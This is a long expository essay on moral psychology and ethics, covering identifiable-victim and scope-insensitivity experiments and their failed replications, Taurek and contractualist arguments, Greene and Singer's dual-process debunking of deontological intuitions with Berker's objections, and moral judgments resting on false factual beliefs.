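Real donations provide some evidence too. In *Compassion for all*, Meier studied the fundraising site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals at once, and found that appeals for larger groups of victims raised more money. These appeals also differ in other ways, so even with Meier's statistical controls, this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Still, both results fit the third explanation well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that large numbers simply make people numb.

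When deciding which of two harms is worse, a learner should probably trust joint evaluation over separate evaluation, because the comparison draws attention to a difference that people would accept as important. But joint evaluation can also make people less generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw only one appeal gave more to a single child than to a group, while people who saw both appeals gave similar amounts to each. Those who saw both were also less likely to give, and they gave less on average.

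### Experiments on identified victims

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out how differently people react to a particular person's death and a statistical death. The usual example is "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 in donations from the public. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, remark that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

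A case like this doesn't show what people were responding to. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible explanations. Identified victims are more vivid than statistical ones. They are certain to suffer without help, while a statistical victim only might. Their misfortune has already happened, so questions of blame arise. They also make up the whole group in danger, as Baby Jessica did. Only the last explanation received strong support.

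Small and Loewenstein then tried to isolate the effect of identification by giving donors no information about the victim. They gave students $10 each in tokens and made half of them, chosen by lot, hand it back. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Students who drew the recipient's number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, while those who would draw it afterwards gave $2.12. The difference was smaller in a field experiment, where people gave $2.93 to build a house for a family a charity had already selected and $2.33 for a family it was about to select.

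In the most famous experiment, Small and colleagues paid 121 people on a university campus $5 to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other had statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. People who saw Rokia's photograph donated an average of $2.83, while those who saw the statistics donated $1.17.

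These letters differed in more than whether they identified a victim. The first said that Rokia's life would change for the better, while the second described a problem so large that $5 could hardly make a visible difference. A donor who wanted to accomplish something definite might have preferred to help Rokia for that reason.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) told Israeli students about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels for a drug. The total was the same in both cases, so a donation for eight children would do eight times as much good. Some students read only that the children were ill, while others also saw their ages, names and photographs. Students who saw these details offered 84 shekels for one child and 43 for all eight. Those who saw no details offered 47 for one child and 44 for eight. In a later experiment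 with real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single identified child and 3.22 to an identified group.

Students who saw one identified child reported more distress, which may explain why they offered more. Identifying the children in the group had no reliable effect on how much students offered.

### The replications

More recent and much larger studies have undermined these findings. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found a correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and receiving more help, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in what people give. The effect was reliable mainly in some settings, such as appeals with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for being in need. A later reanalysis of these results corrected for publication bias and found a correlation of .002.

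Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate the work of Small and colleagues using hypothetical donations and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists their estimate as a partial eta squared of .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in donations explained by the difference between the appeals, so even the upper limit is about 0.3%.

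Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 112 students had suggested that identification matters for one child but not for a group. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans and did not find this pattern. People offered no more for a single identified child than for a single unidentified one.

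People may behave differently when they give away real money. This might help explain why Maier and colleagues found no effect, since the original donors gave cash. It can't explain the second failure, because the original donations in that experiment were hypothetical too. But Majumder and colleagues used a different scale. Their participants could offer at most $5, and many chose the maximum, which may have hidden some differences.

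Online surveys can detect odd patterns in giving, so the problem is not simply the survey method. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) asked 1,403 Americans, recruited through the same online marketplace, how they would divide money between charities. Chan and Feldman reproduced several earlier findings with moderate or large effects. People favoured charities with low overheads (d = 0.70) and charities that helped people in their own country (d = 0.52). They also divided their money between charities when giving it all to one would have done more good. The experiment didn't test whether people prefer identified victims.

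The failed replications are therefore strong evidence against the claim that people generally give more to identified victims, though identification may still increase giving in some circumstances. In the online game with 257,000 players, the effect of identification varied with the people and situations described, and often reversed. Famous cases like Baby Jessica's are also a misleading sample, because we remember them for how much people gave and forget the appeals for named children that failed.

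Scope insensitivity has held up better. The Americans who read about eight sick children did not offer clearly more than those who read about one, although the same sum would have saved all eight. Majumder and colleagues note that this is peculiar in itself, since a larger problem would seem to call for a larger contribution.

### Payments and moral judgments

We might learn little about moral judgment even from a reliable effect on donations. A shopper who offers $25 to save 200,000 birds may be thinking about her rent, or about what she usually gives to good causes. She could offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds and still judge the death of 200,000 to be far worse. Researchers would have to ask her how bad she thinks each loss is.

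Some of these experiments did include a moral question. After deciding what to donate, participants in the Rokia experiment rated how much they felt it was their moral responsibility to help. Small and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings between people who had read about Rokia and people who had read the statistics, although the first group had given more. With only 121 participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference. But in the much larger replication by Majumder and colleagues, which included a similar question, people also felt no greater responsibility for an identified child than for an unidentified one.

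The habit of dividing money between charities is a better example of a moral judgment. In the original research, which Chan and Feldman later repeated, Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska asked people which division of the money was right and, separately, which was most efficient. In some versions, people knew that one charity would do more good with the money but thought it right to give some to the other. Baron and Szymanska called this a bias because they measured donations against a utilitarian standard, on which the right choice is the one that does the most good. Someone who thinks fairness requires helping the people served by both charities will reject that standard, and calling their choice a bias only restates the disagreement.

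Anyone who trains a model with donations as labels should therefore not assume that people give more to those whose lives they consider more important. They may also need to ask people to compare harms directly, since someone who rates two harms similarly when she considers them separately may have no doubt about which is worse.

### Is it a mistake to ignore numbers?

Calling scope insensitivity a moral error requires a normative premise, most obviously that saving more lives is better, other things being equal. This premise doesn't imply how much better it is or how much anyone should pay. Someone who gives all she can spare to save one child cannot give more to save eight, so she might offer the same amount in both cases without making any mistake.

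John Taurek rejected even this premise in a 1977 article, *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines that you have a supply of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek thinks that you may give it all to David if you know and like him. If Taurek himself had no such connection to anyone, he would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance.

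Taurek's reason is that nobody suffers the combined loss of five deaths. If the five die, each loses one life, and David would lose just as much if he died. Taurek accepts that David's death is worse for David and that the other deaths are worse for the five. He sees no further sense in which five deaths are worse than one.

Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible, especially when the numbers are large. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to answer Taurek without adding up losses. Suppose there is one person on each side, so that tossing a coin seems fair, and a second person then joins one side. If you still toss the coin, she can object that you are treating the situation as you would if she were not there. You could take her life into account by letting it break the tie. A defender of Taurek might reply that tossing the coin already does this, because it gives her the same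 chance as everyone else.

Whoever is right, Taurek's argument gives little support to the behaviour in the experiments. He was discussing choices where saving some people means letting others die, and Kogut and Ritov never asked anyone to make such a choice. Each child they described alone also belonged to the group of eight, and the same sum would save the one child or the whole group. If a student has good reason to give 84 shekels to save a child called Sharon, the student has at least as much reason to give it to save Sharon and seven others.

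So the diagnosis needs only the weaker premise that saving a person and others as well is better than saving that person alone. Taurek can accept this, because saving the others too is better for them and worse for nobody. The oil-spill survey has the same structure, since the larger plan included everything in the smaller one. If people really judged the smaller plan more valuable, they were almost certainly mistaken. The bird survey is less clear, because a person might reasonably think that saving a few thousand more waterfowl has little moral importance.

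### Is it a mistake to favour identified people?

The word "identified" has several meanings. In some experiments it means that the donor sees a name and a photograph, and in others that somebody has already chosen the recipient. In debates about public policy, it often means that a particular person is in grave danger, as opposed to many people each facing a small risk. The best philosophical defences of favouring identified people concern people in grave danger.

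The most developed defence comes from contractualism, the view that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. Suppose a mining company can spend its money either on rescuing one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or on safety equipment that will reduce the risk of death for each of 1,000 other miners from 1% to 0.7%. The equipment would save three lives on average. But each of those miners can complain only about missing out on a small reduction in risk, while the trapped miner can complain about being left to die.

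Johann Frick defends this way of comparing complaints in his 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk*. He argues that we should consider how a choice affects each person's prospects at the time we make it, which favours the trapped miner. But he treats contractualism as only one part of morality, so a large enough difference in the number of deaths could still justify buying the equipment.

One objection concerns timing. Before anyone is trapped, a policy of buying the equipment gives every miner a better chance of survival, since it saves about three lives for each one that a rescue would save. All the miners could therefore agree to the policy in advance, yet the company would have to abandon it as soon as it learned who was trapped.

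Michael Otsuka raises another objection in *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. If the company doesn't buy the equipment, some miners will almost certainly die who would otherwise have lived. Each of them will lose as much as the trapped man would have. Otsuka doubts that we should discount their complaints merely because we cannot yet say who they are. Daniels, in his chapter, takes the appeal of helping those in the greatest danger more seriously, but he thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much weight to give it.

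In the same volume, Michael Slote defends the preference differently, arguing that our obligations follow the pattern of a fully developed human empathy, which responds more strongly to people whose danger is immediate to us. If Slote is right, the emotional response that psychologists blame for the error is what makes the preference appropriate. His critics can reply that empathy also responds more strongly to people who look like us, so we would need an independent reason to trust it in one case and not the other.

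Frick's argument does not justify giving more to Rokia. The starving children in the statistics were as real as she was, and many were in as much danger. They were statistical only in that the letter described them with numbers. The argument also does not justify preferring a child with a photograph over an unnamed child with the same illness. Defending that preference would require something like Slote's view, or the claim that donors may choose whom to help, as Taurek allows. Such permission would make the donation acceptable, but it would not mean that the child in the photograph matters more.

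If someone judges that a child's life matters more because he has seen her picture, it is reasonable to call that an error, but the evidence that people make this judgment is poor. Many people seem to think that we should rescue the trapped miner, and philosophers still disagree about whether they are wrong.

### Consistency at a lower level of giving

Small and colleagues also tested how people would resolve the inconsistency in their giving if someone pointed it out. Before asking for donations, they told half of the participants in the Rokia experiment that people typically react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and gave Baby Jessica as an example.

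| Appeal | Average donation without the lesson | Average donation with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

People who had the lesson gave almost equally to the two appeals, but they did so by giving less to Rokia. They did not give significantly more in response to the statistics. Across both appeals, the average donation fell by about a third, from $2.00 to $1.31.

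The participants might have taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and tried to please the researchers. To check this, Small and colleagues gave another 99 people the lesson in one of two forms, saying either that people react more to specific victims or that they react less to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. In a further experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone, but $1.43 when the letter also contained the statistics.

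These experiments were small, and the first had only about thirty people in each group. If identifying a victim affects giving as little as the replications suggest, there may usually be no difference in giving for a lesson to reduce. The researchers also concluded that insight made people callous. The lesson did reduce how much money people gave, but it had no significant effect on how sympathetic they said they felt or how much responsibility they felt to help.

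Thinking carefully does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved help with the cost of treatment. Both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness when they had to do another mental task at the same time. Liberals who could think without distraction helped those patients as much as other patients. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, which compares unusually altruistic people with ordinary adults, reports that both reasoning ability and empathy tend to accompany more impartial and effective helping. Its results are correlations, so they do not show that better reasoning makes people kinder.

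Small and colleagues say that there is no correct value of a life from which to calculate how much people should give, and that we therefore cannot tell from the inconsistency whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. If Save the Children could use every extra dollar to feed a hungry child, the people who never had the lesson did more good than those who did, despite being inconsistent. A learner that checked only whether donors treated the two appeals alike would count the lesson as an improvement. It would need a further moral premise about how much people ought to give to recognize the loss in donations as a harm.

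## Greene and Singer's case against some moral intuitions but not others

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think that people neglect distant and statistical victims because they rely on gut reactions to decide whom they must help. This is part of their larger argument that research on the causes of moral judgment gives us reason to distrust one whole family of moral intuitions, but not its main rival.

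Greene and Singer distrust deontological intuitions, which treat certain acts, such as killing an innocent person or breaking a promise, as wrong even when they would have better results. They would keep consequentialist judgments, which depend only on how good the results would be. Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory. If Greene and Singer are right, a learner could make progress on the dispute between deontology and consequentialism by discounting people's deontological intuitions.

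### Switch and Footbridge

Most of the evidence comes from the two trolley cases discussed earlier, Switch and Footbridge, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, you can turn the trolley onto a sidetrack, and in Footbridge, you would have to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

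The trolley problem is the search for a difference between these cases that would justify the verdicts. One traditional answer, the doctrine of double effect, is that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The man on the bridge is a means because his body stops the trolley, whereas the plan in Switch would work just as well if the other track were empty. But Thomson also described a loop case, in which the other track leads back to the five and only the body of the person on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. That person is a means too, yet turning the trolley still seems acceptable to many people. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, observes that philosophers have found counterexamples to nearly every proposed principle.

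### Dual-process theory

Greene asked what causes the verdicts instead of looking for a justification. According to his dual-process theory, two kinds of mental process compete to produce them. One is fast, automatic and emotional. It produces alarm at the idea of pushing a man to his death, and it usually leads to deontological judgments. The other is a slow, deliberate weighing of harms against benefits, which usually leads to consequentialist judgments. On this account, most people accept turning the trolley in Switch because nothing in the case triggers an emotional response strong enough to override the deliberate weighing.

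Greene and several colleagues first tested the theory in 2001, in two experiments with nine people each. Participants judged between fifty and sixty-one dilemmas while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as personal if the proposed act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. By this test, Footbridge is personal and Switch is impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers associate with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas they associate with working memory.

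Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that this compares people's reactions to different stories. It does not show that people who would push the man used different parts of the brain from people who would not. A larger 2004 study came closer, finding that consequentialist answers to difficult personal dilemmas went with more activity in an area that supports abstract reasoning. But as Berker notes, they also went with more activity in an area that researchers connect with emotion.

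The theory also predicts that people will take longer to accept a personal harm than to reject it, because they must first overcome the alarm. In the 2001 study, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to call such an act appropriate and 5.0 seconds to call it inappropriate. However, the personal dilemmas included cases such as an architect considering pushing a hateful boss off a building just to be rid of him. Almost everyone rejected these acts quickly, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate". Greene and his colleagues later acknowledged that no reliable difference remained once they removed the unsuitable cases.

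Berker calls the original analysis statistically invalid. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), an unpublished work in progress, Greene replies that the test was standard but accepts that a further analysis would have revealed the problem. He thinks a 2008 experiment provides better evidence. Some of its 82 participants did a distracting task with digits while they judged the dilemmas. The task slowed their consequentialist judgments but not their deontological ones, as the theory predicts. It did not make consequentialist judgments less common.

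Many researchers have since tried to change people's verdicts by encouraging or hindering deliberate thought, using instructions to think carefully, time limits or patterns to memorise. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. On average, people who could think more deliberately gave slightly more consequentialist answers, but the effect was not statistically significant, either overall or for personal dilemmas alone. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which about 1,100 people gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% when they had to wait, which is, if anything, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

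Greene can cite other evidence, especially from patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. In one study, patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion were three times as likely as other people to accept pushing the man. Two other teams found similar patterns in patients with brain injuries. Berker remarks that many people with such injuries make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so it is odd to treat them as models for improving moral judgment.

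Quinlan and Cohen have a more basic objection to researchers' practice of counting each "yes" as a sign of consequentialist reasoning and each "no" as a sign of deontological reasoning. Some people may answer at random or think about something else, such as what a decent person would do. An experiment that classifies answers this way cannot also test whether the classification is correct. The evidence from patients is still good reason to think that emotion contributes to people's resistance to pushing the man, but the claim that deliberation makes people more consequentialist has much weaker support.

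### Personal force

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tried to find out which feature of Footbridge people react to. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of the story. In every version, a bystander called Joe can save five workmen by making another workman fall from the bridge. The versions differ in whether Joe touches the man, stands near him, or uses what the researchers call personal force. Joe uses personal force if the force that directly moves the victim comes from his own muscles, as when he pushes with his hands or a rigid object. Shooting someone does not count, because an explosion propels the bullet.

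| How Joe makes the man fall | Touches him | Stands near him | Uses personal force | People who found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | No | Yes | No | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Touch and distance made no significant difference, but personal force did. A second experiment, with 91 people, had a similar result. In its scenario, five swimmers will drown unless somebody lightens a speedboat by removing a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people rated pushing him out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he falls off the back 3.3.

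But personal force does not always make an act seem worse. In a third experiment, with 366 people, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would turn the trolley. In one version Joe pushes him out of the way. In another Joe knocks him off while rushing past, without intending to but knowing that he will. Joe kills the man with personal force in both versions, but people judged the deliberate push more harshly, and they found the collision no worse than turning a trolley towards someone. Greene and colleagues then reanalysed people's ratings of 19 older dilemmas on the same seven-point scale. When the harm was a means to an end, the average was 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it. When the harm was a side effect, the averages were 4.53 and 4.25, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

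Some people who rejected the push in the bridge experiment may also have doubted that it would save the five. After the participants had answered, Greene and colleagues asked them what would probably happen if Joe did this in real life. Those who thought the outcome would probably be worse than the story described judged the act less acceptable (p = .02).

Berker considers this a competing explanation of the results. Greene replies that the researchers adjusted for people's expectations, which shrank the difference between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%. The doubts may not even be a cause of the verdicts, since people who already disapproved of the push could have convinced themselves that it would fail.

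So personal force seems to influence these judgments. But 37% of people still rejected the act when Joe used a distant switch, and personal force cannot explain their answer.

### The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Singer asks why it should matter whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. He answers that it does not matter at all. Berker sets out the argument that he and Greene share roughly as follows:

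1. The emotional process that produces deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no real force as evidence about what is right.

Greene thinks this is a fair statement of his argument, though he prefers the weaker conclusion that the findings cast doubt on deontological judgments but not on consequentialist ones. He agrees that no experiment can establish the second step, the normative premise. Most people seem to accept it. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's intuitions respond to direct physical force, even though people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant.

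Berker distinguishes this argument from three worse ones. The first is that deontological intuitions are unreliable because they come from emotion, but this simply assumes that emotion is a poor guide to morality. The second is that emotional reactions are unreliable because they are crude shortcuts, but we can know that a shortcut gives wrong answers only if we already know the right ones. The third is that these reactions are unreliable because they evolved, but our capacity for consequentialist reasoning evolved too. Greene agrees that none of the three works as a proof.

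### Berker's objections and Greene's replies

Berker makes four objections to the argument from morally irrelevant factors. The first, which he considers the least serious, is that researchers have not correctly identified what deontological intuitions respond to. Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but the turntable will crush a bystander. Pushing it is a personal harm by the standards of the 2001 study, yet Kamm thinks you may do it.

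Greene concedes that those standards were wrong. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (Greene 2009), he argues that his dual-process theory does not depend on them, and he now offers personal force as a better account of what matters in Footbridge. Berker asks whether people would object any less if you forced the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricked him into stepping backwards. Greene answers that he never claimed personal force was the only thing people respond to. This reply protects his finding but weakens his case against deontology, because an argument about force does not apply to deontological intuitions about lies and broken promises, which involve no physical force.

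Berker next objects that a factor may seem irrelevant only because we have described it badly. The difference between two killings sounds trivial if we say that one happens at closer quarters, but less trivial if we say that one creates a new danger to somebody while the other redirects an existing danger.

Greene thinks this confuses two questions. If something relevant always accompanied personal force, the experiments would have failed to isolate personal force, and the first premise would be at fault. He argues that they did isolate it, because using a pole and using a nearby switch differ in hardly any other way. Kumar and May reply that personal force has a substantial effect only in combination with other features. In their view, people are responding to harm that someone inflicts actively, on purpose and by direct force. The law has a similar category, battery, and it is not obvious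 that morality should ignore it.

Each side is right about a different comparison. Joe acts on purpose whether he uses the pole or the trapdoor, so accepting one and rejecting the other is hard to defend. Switch and Footbridge differ in more than force, because the plan uses the victim only in Footbridge. Someone who thinks this matters can admit that personal force distorts people's judgments and still distinguish the two cases.

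Berker's third objection is that consequentialist judgments may have a similar fault, because they may ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the person who dies is a separate individual who gains nothing from the survival of the five. Greene uses dual-process theory to reply that people who make consequentialist judgments about trolleys are consciously applying a rule of counting lives. They therefore know what they are responding to, and it cannot be personal force, because the number of lives is the same with or without it. People who give deontological answers often cannot say what made them treat two cases differently.

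Somebody can know exactly which rule she is applying and still be applying a bad one. Imagine a judge who sentences burglars only by the value of what they took. She can explain every sentence, and race never influences her, but she ignores whether anyone forced the burglar to steal. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether counting lives leaves out something just as important, and research into how people count lives cannot settle their disagreement.

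Greene's argument has one advantage in a debate. Nearly everyone, including most deontologists, agrees that personal force by itself is irrelevant, so his argument can trouble people who disagree with him. The opposing argument could still be correct, but it will mostly convince people who already reject consequentialism, because consequentialists deny the relevance of the things they are accused of ignoring.

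Berker's most serious objection is that the neuroscience adds no support to the argument. If we delete the word "emotional", the argument is just as plausible as before. It depends entirely on which features people respond to and whether those features matter morally, and Berker thinks we judge the second question by reflection, not experiment. He allows that brain research might give us hints, but these would not be part of the argument, just as a friend's suggestion of a theorem may help you find a proof without becoming part of it.

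Greene agrees that brain scans are not essential to his argument and that science alone cannot tell us what we ought to do, but he holds that science can still contribute. His example is racial bias in juries. As with our judge, a charge of bias needs evidence as well as a moral premise.

This is a good reply on behalf of psychology. Nobody could have worked out by reflection alone that people respond to personal force and not to touch, and an earlier experiment had wrongly pointed to touch. But the studies that corrected it used questionnaires, so Berker's narrower point about neuroscience stands. Greene needs the brain research mainly to support dual-process theory, and he needs that theory mainly to explain why the same suspicion should not apply to consequentialist judgments.

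### Unfamiliar problems

*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene 2014) adds a second argument. The title refers to a camera with both automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for portraits and landscapes because the manufacturer has learned from many earlier photographs. For a new kind of picture, the photographer has to adjust the camera by hand. Greene thinks that we can likewise trust our emotional reactions only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or our own experience. Where all three have given us too little experience of a problem, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our gut reactions gave good answers. For such problems, including climate change, Greene thinks we should switch to deliberate reasoning, which he believes will lead us towards consequentialism.

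One of Greene's examples concerns a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love. He asks us to suppose that both have been sterilized. People may feel disgusted by incest because it caused genetic disease among our ancestors' children, but that danger is absent here. Greene concludes that if the relationship does no harm overall, and nobody can offer a reason against it apart from the feeling, then we have no reason to think it wrong. He does not claim that it is definitely acceptable.

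This approach would suit a learner, because it seems to show when intuitions are unreliable without requiring anyone to say which ones are correct. Greene claims that it works whatever standard we use for dealing with a problem well. But it is difficult to decide which problems are unfamiliar, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale 2020) criticizes this notion of unfamiliarity. Kumar and May accept that we should distrust intuitions about matters we have too little experience with, but they doubt that deontological intuitions in general are of this kind. For example, our intuitions about property may be a poor guide to modern inequalities of wealth, while our intuitions about freedom and self-respect may identify exactly what is wrong with slavery.

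The philosopher Peter Railton defends gut reactions by arguing that they often express skills and knowledge acquired through experience that we cannot easily put into words. His best-known example is the story of Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use protection and suffer no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to explain why, and Greene takes this as evidence that their condemnation is an inflexible reflex. Railton suggests that people are responding to the risk. Incest often damages families, and Julie and Mark were lucky, like someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody. Some experiments also suggest that most people do not believe the story's claim that the act was harmless.

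Railton's defence works best where people find out about their mistakes. A child who betrays a friend soon sees how the friend reacts, but someone with a mistaken view about eating meat might hold it for eighty years without anything correcting it. This limits how much we should trust intuitions shaped by experience. It is also a problem for Greene, because people may have dealt with a familiar moral question for centuries and learned very little from it.

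Even if our gut reactions fail us on new problems, it does not follow that we should become consequentialists. Greene's description of the manual mode includes applying explicit moral rules and checking our judgments for consistency, and a deontologist can do both. Critics also object that Greene has changed the question, because we can ask which way of thinking best solves a problem only after we have agreed on what counts as a solution. Almost everyone wants to prevent a climate catastrophe, so advice on how to do it could be valuable. But deontologists and consequentialists disagree about what we should aim at and what we may do to achieve it. On this assessment, the second argument offers at most a rule of thumb for pursuing goals that people already share.

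### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May object to sweeping debunking arguments with what they call the debunker's dilemma. They think the clearly bad influences on moral judgment, such as wording and incidental disgust, have small effects, while the influences with large effects, such as evolution and emotion, are not clearly bad.

A powerful influence on moral judgment may be hard to condemn, because whether a process is defective depends on what it responds to and what else shapes the resulting beliefs. Suppose a child's parents punish her whenever she makes them angry. If they get angry mainly when people lie, steal or hurt each other, she will learn a good deal about right and wrong, even though anger sounds like a hopeless guide to morality. Kumar and May conclude that a very general process will rarely be defective in every case, although they do not claim to have proved that it never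 could be.

Personal force appears to avoid both sides of the dilemma. It seems morally irrelevant by itself, and it affects people's judgments, since the share who accept the killing nearly doubles when Joe uses a switch instead of a pole. But it avoids the dilemma only for the narrow class of judgments about deliberately sacrificing one person to save others. To discredit deontological intuitions in general, Greene has to appeal to automatic emotion, and then he faces the dilemma again.

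### Which verdict should change

Only the part of the argument about pairs of verdicts survives. Suppose someone accepts dropping a man through a trapdoor but rejects pushing him with a pole. If only personal force explains the difference, and personal force is irrelevant, then they have no good reason to treat the two acts differently. They can remove the inconsistency by accepting both or rejecting both.

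Learning that force influences people's answers does not tell us which answers are wrong. If both acts are acceptable, 67% of people in the experiment were wrong about the pole and 41% were wrong about the trapdoor, an average of 54%. If neither act is acceptable, 33% were wrong about the pole and 59% about the trapdoor, an average of 46%. About half of the answers are wrong either way, mostly because people are so evenly divided.

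A result of this kind can also weaken a general principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers often defend by pointing out that it fits people's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. If the verdicts differ because of personal force, they don't support the doctrine. In the experiment with 366 people, Greene and colleagues found that without personal force it made no difference whether a death was a means or a side effect. But in their reanalysis of older dilemmas it did make a difference, with averages of 3.58 for means and 4.25 for side effects. The doctrine may therefore keep some of its intuitive support.

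Greene hopes that science will eventually uncover everything that draws us away from consequentialism, and that we will then regard all of it as irrelevant. Thomson moved in the opposite direction, concluding in a 2008 article that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in Switch, which brings that case into line with Footbridge. Both would remove the difference between the two verdicts, so a learner would need some further moral reason to choose between their positions.

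## Moral judgments that rest on false factual beliefs

People also misjudge acts because they are wrong about the facts. The judge in our example wrongly believed that the boy carried a knife. That mistake gave us a better reason to revise her sentence than the suspicion of racial bias did, because it showed whether the sentence was too harsh or too lenient.

Suppose a woman sees sheep struggling while a farmer shears them, and condemns the practice. We can set out her reasoning as a moral principle, a factual belief and a verdict:

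1. It is wrong to cause an animal pain for the sake of something we could easily do without.
2. Shearing causes sheep pain.
3. So shearing is wrong.

She then learns that the farmer does not hurt the sheep, which struggle only because they dislike being held. Her principle may still be true, but it no longer supports her verdict. To conclude that shearing is acceptable, she would need the further moral premise that nothing else counts against it. She may also object to frightening animals, or to using them at all, and shearing could be wrong for a reason she hasn't thought of.

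She was not necessarily unreasonable before, either. *As You Were* (2018) points out that someone can be warranted in believing that an act causes distress, and so in condemning it, even when it causes none.

How much her confidence in the verdict should fall depends on how much of its support came from the false belief. Suppose she was 90% sure that shearing hurts, 95% sure that it is wrong if it hurts, and 20% sure that it is wrong if it doesn't. Her confidence that shearing is wrong should have been about 88% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2), and it should fall to 20% when she learns that shearing doesn't hurt. Another visitor, who opposes nearly all use of animals, might be 85% sure that even painless shearing is wrong. If his other probabilities match hers, the same discovery should lower his confidence only from 94% to 85%.

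### Finding out whether the belief matters

A learner seldom knows such figures. People also often rationalise a judgment by defending it with beliefs that have little to do with why they hold it. If the woman is rationalising when she talks about pain, correcting her belief will not change her verdict.

The simplest way to test whether someone's moral judgment rests on a false belief is to ask for their reasons, but they may not know them, or may mention only those they expect the listener to accept. Researchers can instead vary the belief, for example by telling some people that shearing hurts sheep and others that it doesn't. This works only if people believe what the researchers tell them, which is also a problem for trolley experiments. The most direct test is to find people who already hold the false belief, correct it, and see whether their judgments change.

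If people's judgments change after a false belief is corrected, the belief was probably one of the grounds for those judgments. If their judgments don't change, they may have rejected the correction, the belief may never have mattered to them, or it may have mattered alongside other grounds that are sufficient without it. Researchers therefore need to measure both the belief and the judgment after the correction.

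### Julie and Mark

The story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, became famous as evidence that people condemn some acts without reasons. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues wrote it so that the usual objections would not apply. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep the night secret and feel closer afterwards. In interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia, an experimenter challenged each objection a student raised. Only 20% said the act was OK at first, and only 32% at the end. Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding when someone stubbornly maintains a judgment while admitting they cannot support it. Stanley et al. (2019) note that researchers have found similar effects for other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

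Haidt argues that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and people look for reasons afterwards. If so, correcting their factual beliefs would usually not change the verdict. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had a good reason for their verdict, because they did not believe that the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that sex would not damage their relationship and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences.

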